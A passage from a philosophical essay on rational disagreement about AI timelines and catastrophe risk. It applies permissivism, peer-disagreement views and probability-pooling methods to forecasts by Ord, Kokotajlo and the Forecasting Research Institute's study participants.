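A poor record gives a forecaster a reason to change how she forecasts, even though it doesn't prove that her earlier credences were irrational. If she has seen her standards fail on many independent questions, she can't reasonably keep trusting them in the way Schoenfield requires, at least for similar questions. A permissivist can therefore say that both slow and fast forecasts were rational in 2022 and that far fewer of the slow ones are rational now. A defender of uniqueness can say that the slow forecasts were already mistaken in 2022, and we can't tell from the scores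 alone which of them is right.

Scores are even less useful for judging forecasts of catastrophe. If there has been none by 2100, the sceptics' median probability for that outcome will have been only 1.25 times the worried group's. If there has been one, the worried group's median probability will have been about 170 times the sceptics', but hardly anyone will be left to compare the forecasts.

The two sides' forecasts of AI's abilities may not show which side is right about the risk. One of the 33 quick questions was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic put the probability at 20%, and the median worried participant put it at 10%. The sceptics' median probability of a catastrophe was 0.12% if AI did solve such problems and 0.10% if it didn't. So by the sceptics' own estimates, they could be badly wrong about how fast AI learns mathematics without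 being wrong about the risk.

### Two worldviews, hidden evidence or mistakes?

A permissivist can argue that both sides were rational and started from different but permitted worldviews. The study partly supports this, since the participants knew each other's arguments and, after up to a hundred hours of work, still disagreed about how far to trust theory and which parts of history to compare AI with. But this shows only where the disagreement came from. For both sides to be rational, the range of permissible credences must also include odds that differ by a factor of about 210.

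Unshared evidence must explain some of the gap, since the sceptics had years of experience with dramatic predictions that failed, and the worried group had years of experience with AI research. But participants had eight weeks to describe the most important parts of that experience. To justify most of the gap, the unshared evidence would have to be both extremely strong and almost impossible to communicate.

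Mistakes are the most likely explanation for much of the disagreement. The scores show that superforecasters and experts often underestimated the speed of AI progress, and AI Impacts' surveys show how much the wording of a question can change researchers' answers. People also struggle to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a hundred, which alone is a tenfold difference. But the worried group could have overestimated the risk for other reasons, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from each side's mistakes. A more modest permissivism also remains possible. If we corrected every mistake, Blake might be at 2% and Yael at 8%, and we would still have to ask whether the evidence allowed both.

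## Ord's case for broad timelines: how to respond to expert disagreement

Most people who need an AI timeline will never debate one at length, but they must decide how to respond to lasting disagreement among people who have studied the question closely. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord advises them to adopt a broad distribution, which gives substantial probability to a wide range of dates, rather than pick a side.

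Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance that such AI arrives sooner and a 10% chance that it arrives later. A timeline this broad can still give an exact probability for every date, unlike an imprecise credence. When Wiblin (2026) interviewed him in July, Ord still had a median of 2038, but said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

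### Why be broad?

One of Ord's two reasons for broad timelines is that very well-informed people disagree too much for a narrow forecast to be reasonable. Someone who is nearly sure of a date must think that equally capable people who expect a different date are almost certainly wrong. But when two equally capable people disagree, each is the one who sees things more clearly about half the time. Many of these people also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can assess.

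His other reason is that the experts' own distributions are broad. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. (By November, he expected superintelligence in 2027.) His early 2026 distribution gave 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later ones. If a government prepared only for the most likely term, there would be a 65% chance, by Kokotajlo's estimate, that it had prepared for the wrong one.

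Ord suspects that some public disputes about timelines come from people describing different parts of similar distributions. For example, one person says that AI could transform the world in a few years and another says that 10 to 20 years is more likely, but Ord believes both claims.

But two people can follow Ord's advice and still disagree. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, while Kokotajlo's median of 2030 implied at least a one in two chance over the same period. Both forecasts come from broad distributions, and although their milestones differ somewhat, the probabilities are the same as Ruth's and Paul's.

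Some of Ord's readers objected to his milestone because the ability to take over the world and the doubling of technological progress might come years apart, and people may argue for a long time about whether either has happened. A distribution could then be broad partly because the question is vague. Ord replied that a sharper milestone would be less useful. Forecasters predicting when AI could do 99% of remote jobs have to worry about the last 1%, which might include jobs that the law reserves for humans, and must still work out how the date they predict relates to the one that matters.

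### The mayor and the volcano

Ord also warns that uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to believe whichever credible timeline they prefer. He compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also find that outcome credible.

The mayor's mistake has little to do with permissivism, although this sounds like an argument against it. He hears a probability of 20% and acts as if it were zero. A permissivist can say that several credences are rational on the same evidence without including zero among them. Ord is talking about the range of outcomes that a single forecast treats as possible, whereas a permissible range contains different forecasts.

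Suppose instead that one volcanologist says 5% and an equally good one says 35%, and the mayor adopts 5% because evacuation drills are unpopular. If both credences are rational, he has at least chosen a rational one. Interpersonal permissivism still doesn't justify his choice, because it permits him only the credence that his own standards support, and the unpopularity of drills isn't evidence about volcanoes. A defender of intrapersonal permissivism might let practical considerations decide, but the danger to the town seems a better reason for caution than the unpopularity of drills is for complacency. So Ord's warning counts against using permissivism to justify a convenient credence, but not against permissivism itself.

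Ord's first reason for broad timelines is a stronger challenge to the view that both volcanologists may keep their own estimates. If they are equals and know it, perhaps neither should keep hers.

### Splitting the difference

Philosophers call people "epistemic peers" if they are equally well informed and equally good at assessing the evidence. In a well-known 2007 example, David Christensen imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads and have been right equally often in the past. One is confident that each diner owes $43, and the other that each owes $45. It seems obvious that both should become much less confident, and conciliationists think the same is true of many serious disagreements.

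The strictest version of conciliation is the equal weight view, on which each person should give a peer's opinion the same weight as her own. At the other extreme are steadfast views, on which a person may keep her credence even though she knows that a peer disagrees.

Thomas Kelly's total evidence view is in between. Suppose the reports about AI support a credence of exactly 20%, so Ruth has assessed them correctly and Paul hasn't. On the equal weight view, both should move to the midpoint between their credences. Kelly objects that it then no longer matters what the reports support. He thinks Ruth and Paul should take account of both the reports and each other's opinions, and therefore end up closer to 20% than the midpoint is. This is plausible, but it is hard to apply when nobody can tell who assessed the reports correctly. It also needs some adjustment if the reports permit both credences,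 because they then don't favour one person's number over the other's.

The equal weight view leaves open how to find the middle. The obvious method is to average the probabilities, which gives Ruth and Paul 35%. Another is to multiply their odds together and take the square root, which gives the geometric mean of the odds. Ruth's odds are 1/4 and Paul's are 1, so the result is 1/2, a credence of about 33%. The two methods can differ much more when one credence is very small, as it was in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of catastrophic risk.

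| Credences | Average of the probabilities | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 50% (Ruth and Paul) | 35% | 33% |
| 0.12% and 20% (the sceptics' and the worried group's final medians) | 10% | 1.7% |

An advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether people pool their credences before or after they receive new evidence. If a report doubles everyone's odds, Ruth moves to 33% and Paul to 67%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 50%. Pooling first and then doubling the odds also gives 50%. With simple averages, pooling after the report gives 50%, but pooling before it gives 52%. This discrepancy disappears if the weights in the average also change. Paul thought the report more likely than Ruth did, so his credence should get slightly more weight once the report appears.

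Averaging is the right method if you think one of the two has the right probability but have no idea which. Mira combined her two explanations this way, and one can mix statistical models the same way. Ord seems to have something similar in mind when he says that one could do a lot worse than a mixture of the timelines of three experts, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil.

Such a mixture is usually broader than the timelines that go into it. Suppose one expert gives each year from 2027 to 2036 a 10% chance, and another gives each year from 2037 to 2046 a 10% chance. The average gives each of the twenty years a 5% chance, so it is twice as wide as either expert's distribution. In general, the variance of the mixture (a measure of its spread) is the average variance of the experts' distributions plus the variance of their means. Here that is 8.25 + 25 = 33.25, so the standard deviation (the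 square root of the variance) rises from 2.9 years to 5.8.

It matters that we average probabilities and not dates. If we averaged the experts' earliest dates, their medians and so on, we would get a distribution from 2032 to 2041, no broader than either original. It would also rule out the years from 2027 to 2031, which one expert thought 50% likely to contain the milestone. Averaging dates would make sense if both experts were off by a few years in opposite directions. It makes much less sense if they disagree about whether AI can soon automate AI research, because the answer is probably yes or no, not something in between.

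### When a peer may be rational too

If uniqueness is true and Ruth and Paul have the same evidence, at least one of them has made a mistake. Ruth has no independent reason to think the mistake is Paul's, so his disagreement is evidence that she has reasoned badly. If permissivism is true, perhaps neither has made a mistake, and Ruth no longer has this reason to move her timeline toward Paul's.

Kelly argued in 2010 that the equal weight view needs uniqueness. Suppose the evidence permits a credence of either 20% or 21%. Ruth has one and Paul has the other, and each agrees that the other's credence is perfectly reasonable. Kelly sees no reason why either must change. Anyone who says that peers must always split the difference has to deny that such cases exist.

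Ballantyne and Coffman (2011), in *Uniqueness, Evidence, and Rationality*, accept that the equal weight view carries this commitment, and think it makes the view harder to defend. They argue that if uniqueness is true, a factor can affect which attitudes are rational for a person only by affecting what evidence she has. Ruth's upbringing, for instance, could affect which credence is rational for her only by giving her different evidence. They consider this highly controversial, and don't think White's argument for uniqueness, the strongest they know of, is enough to justify it.

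Others deny the connection between conciliationism and uniqueness. Lee (2013), in *Conciliationism Without Uniqueness*, rejects both Kelly's argument and Ballantyne and Coffman's improved version of it. According to *Does Conciliationism Carry a Problematic Commitment to Uniqueness?* (2017), Kelly's argument is ambiguous between permissivism about one person's options and permissivism that depends on people's different backgrounds.

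Christensen's *Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity* gives the most useful reply. It distinguishes rationality-peers, who are as likely as you are to respond rationally to the evidence, from accuracy-peers, who are as likely as you are to get the right answer. For example, if a thermometer gives a different reading from your guess about the temperature, you should probably change your guess, even though the thermometer isn't rational at all.

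Christensen imagines two detectives, Bruno and Callie, who usually agree and have been right equally often when they disagreed. They now study the same file, and each becomes confident that a different person committed the crime. An oracle then tells them that permissivism is true and that both responded to the file with perfect rationality. Bruno now has no reason to worry that he was irrational. But he still has good reason to think that Callie is as likely as he is to be right, so he should become less confident.

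Whether everyone in Bruno's position must do the same depends on the kind of permissivism. If any coherent set of credences is rational, Bruno could have started with credences that made it rational to ignore Callie. Christensen points out that a stricter permissivism could rule out such credences, just as it could rule out those of a detective who becomes more confident that a suspect is guilty after learning that someone planted the evidence. Under this stricter view, people can rationally disagree about a great deal but must still take the opinions of accuracy-peers into account.

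This makes conciliation depend on track records like Bruno's and Callie's, which nobody has for the arrival of advanced AI. Ruth could compare her short-term forecasts with Paul's, or check how well each of them has forecast other technologies. If she finds nothing that favours either of them, it would be odd for her to conclude that she is more accurate.

One can also defend some conciliation even if evidence supports exactly one credence and rational people can miss it. *Could've Thought Otherwise* compares assessing evidence to polling an electorate, where even the best pollsters get slightly different results. An average of several polls is usually more accurate than a single poll. But two good polls of the same electorate shouldn't give 20% and 50%. If each forecaster's reading of the evidence typically missed by five percentage points, independently of the other's, a thirty-point gap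 would be more than four times the typical difference between them. Either their readings are much less reliable than that, or something other than random error explains the gap.

### How permissivism might collapse

Levinstein argues in *Permissive Rationality and Sensitivity* (2015) that permissivists should be conciliatory too. He considers Alice, who plans to ignore the credence of Bob, who has the same evidence and is just as rational. To justify this, Alice must think that once she knows her own credence, Bob's tells her nothing more about the truth. That is a strong claim, since even a poll of 500 people adds some information to a poll of 5,000, and Alice has no evidence that Bob's credence is less informative than hers.

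Levinstein illustrates the oddity with 500 independent claims. Alice gives each a credence of 0.6, and Bob gives each 0.4. Alice should then be 99.9996% confident that more than half are true, while Bob should give this a probability of 0.0002%. If they remain steadfast, each could sensibly bet a fortune against the other while admitting that taking the other side would have been just as rational.

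This argument shows at most that they should move, and they may still end up with different credences. Levinstein's other argument is more dangerous for permissivists. Suppose Nina has the same evidence as Ruth and Paul, but knows that she has assessed it badly and doesn't know whose assessment is rational. If she learns that Ruth's way of assigning credences is rational, it seems that she should adopt it. The same goes for Paul's. The argument then runs as follows:

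1. Nina learns that Ruth's way is rational and adopts it. She then learns that Paul's is rational too. Her new credence is whatever Ruth's way recommends to someone who knows both facts.
2. If she had heard about Paul first, her final credence would have been whatever Paul's way recommends to someone who knows both facts.
3. The order in which she learns the same two facts shouldn't affect where she ends up.
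4. So Ruth's way and Paul's way recommend the same credence to anyone who knows that both are rational.

The conclusion applies to Ruth and Paul. Once they know that both are fully rational, they have to agree about the milestone and everything else, though the argument doesn't determine whether they should agree on 20%, 35% or another number. Permissivism would then be true only of people who don't know which other credences are rational. White's opponents were reluctant to retreat to that position when he asked whether the juror could know that her case was permissive. Levinstein mentions, however, that Stewart Cohen accepts a similar result.

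Levinstein's principle of deference is much weaker than the one Greco and Hedden use against permissivism, because it requires only that there could be at least one person like Nina. But it still requires a lot of her. When she learns that Ruth's way is rational, she may already suspect that there are other rational ways she hasn't heard of, so it isn't clear why she should adopt Ruth's 20% exactly rather than treat it as one sample from an unknown range. Levinstein answers that Ruth's way is the only one Nina knows is rational, and that if Nina keeps her own credence, she risks remaining irrational when she could have avoided it. A permissivist who cares more about accuracy than about being certainly rational, as in the reply to Schultheis, doesn't have to accept this.

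Levinstein suggests another way to avoid the problem. Learning that a particular rational person was drawn to a way of assigning credences may give us more information than learning only that it is rational. Some gamblers have a knack for picking horses but can't explain it, and some weather forecasters do better than others even when nobody can say why the data support 0.8 over 0.7. If Alice has such a knack, her preference for one rational credence over another is evidence for the one she prefers.

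Levinstein imagines two children, Max and Eve, to show that a less rational person can have more accurate beliefs. Max was born with the one perfectly rational set of starting credences. Evolution gave Eve strong opinions about people and physical objects that she has no justification for but that happen to be accurate. They bet their lunch money every day, and Eve keeps winning, so eventually it is rational for Max to start trusting her.

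This account explains well why hunches about faces and falling objects deserve some trust, but it gives less support to hunches about when advanced AI will arrive. Evolution didn't select for the ability to forecast AI, and forecasters haven't had thousands of past cases to learn from. Levinstein himself says that if Alice has no specific information about how she and Bob formed their starting credences, she has little reason to favour her own.

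Treating Ruth's attraction to 20% as evidence also weakens the case as a counterexample to uniqueness. She and Paul may then have slightly different total evidence, so a defender of uniqueness can allow them different credences.

### A timeline for someone who has to choose today

The minister has no hunch of his own about AI. If he thinks Ruth and Paul are equally likely to be right, averaging their probabilities gives him 35%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives him 33%. Both are above 30%, so he should fund the emergency plan. If he uses a weighted average of their probabilities, he should reject the plan only if he gives Ruth more than twice as much weight as Paul. He doesn't need to decide whether uniqueness is true to do this. If it is, his weights represent how likely each is to have found the rational credence, and if it isn't, they can represent how accurate he expects each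 to be.

He should be careful about whose estimates he counts. If two of Ruth's colleagues adopt her 20%, the average of the four published figures is 27.5%, and the plan loses its funding although nobody has learned anything about AI. For this reason, one reader of Ord's essay states probabilities close to the view they held before deferring to others. Deferring makes that reader's timeline a little broader and its median later, but also raises the probability of a very early date. Pooling would be much easier if forecasters published their probabilities from both before and after deferring.

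Some people defer to others without using a formula. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Part of the remaining 25% is there because some smart people seem to think a later date is possible.

The minister should also check when each expert last updated. In July, before METR's report on Anthropic, Ord told Wiblin that his median was 2038. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026) reproduces lectures from later that year in which Paul Christiano said that AI will probably improve much faster within a year or two. Four months of news may explain part of the difference between them, and averaging an old forecast with a new one gives too much weight to what people thought before the news arrived.

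A broad timeline doesn't by itself determine what to work on. The reader who states probabilities before deferring agrees that timelines should be broad, but still thinks most people should focus on early dates, partly because this reader finds them likelier than Ord does, with perhaps a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. The reader also argues that early arrival would be more dangerous, that fewer people are working on the problems now, and that the work would usually remain useful if AI came later. Ord thinks governments do too little about early arrival, but worries that people who already work on AI risk may neglect slower projects. For example, a book might take five years to have any effect. On his timeline, there is a one in five chance that it would come too late, so it would keep 80% of its expected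 value. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz, whose own timeline is much shorter, similarly rejects plans that assume superintelligence won't come in 2027, as well as plans that fail if it doesn't.

Ruth's position is harder than the minister's, because she has studied the reports herself and finds her reasons for 20% convincing. If her record is no better than Paul's, both Christensen and Levinstein give her grounds to move towards his estimate, even if her 20% was fully rational. She can still tell the minister that her own reading of the reports gives 20%, as long as she adds that she would no longer bet at those odds now that she has heard Paul.
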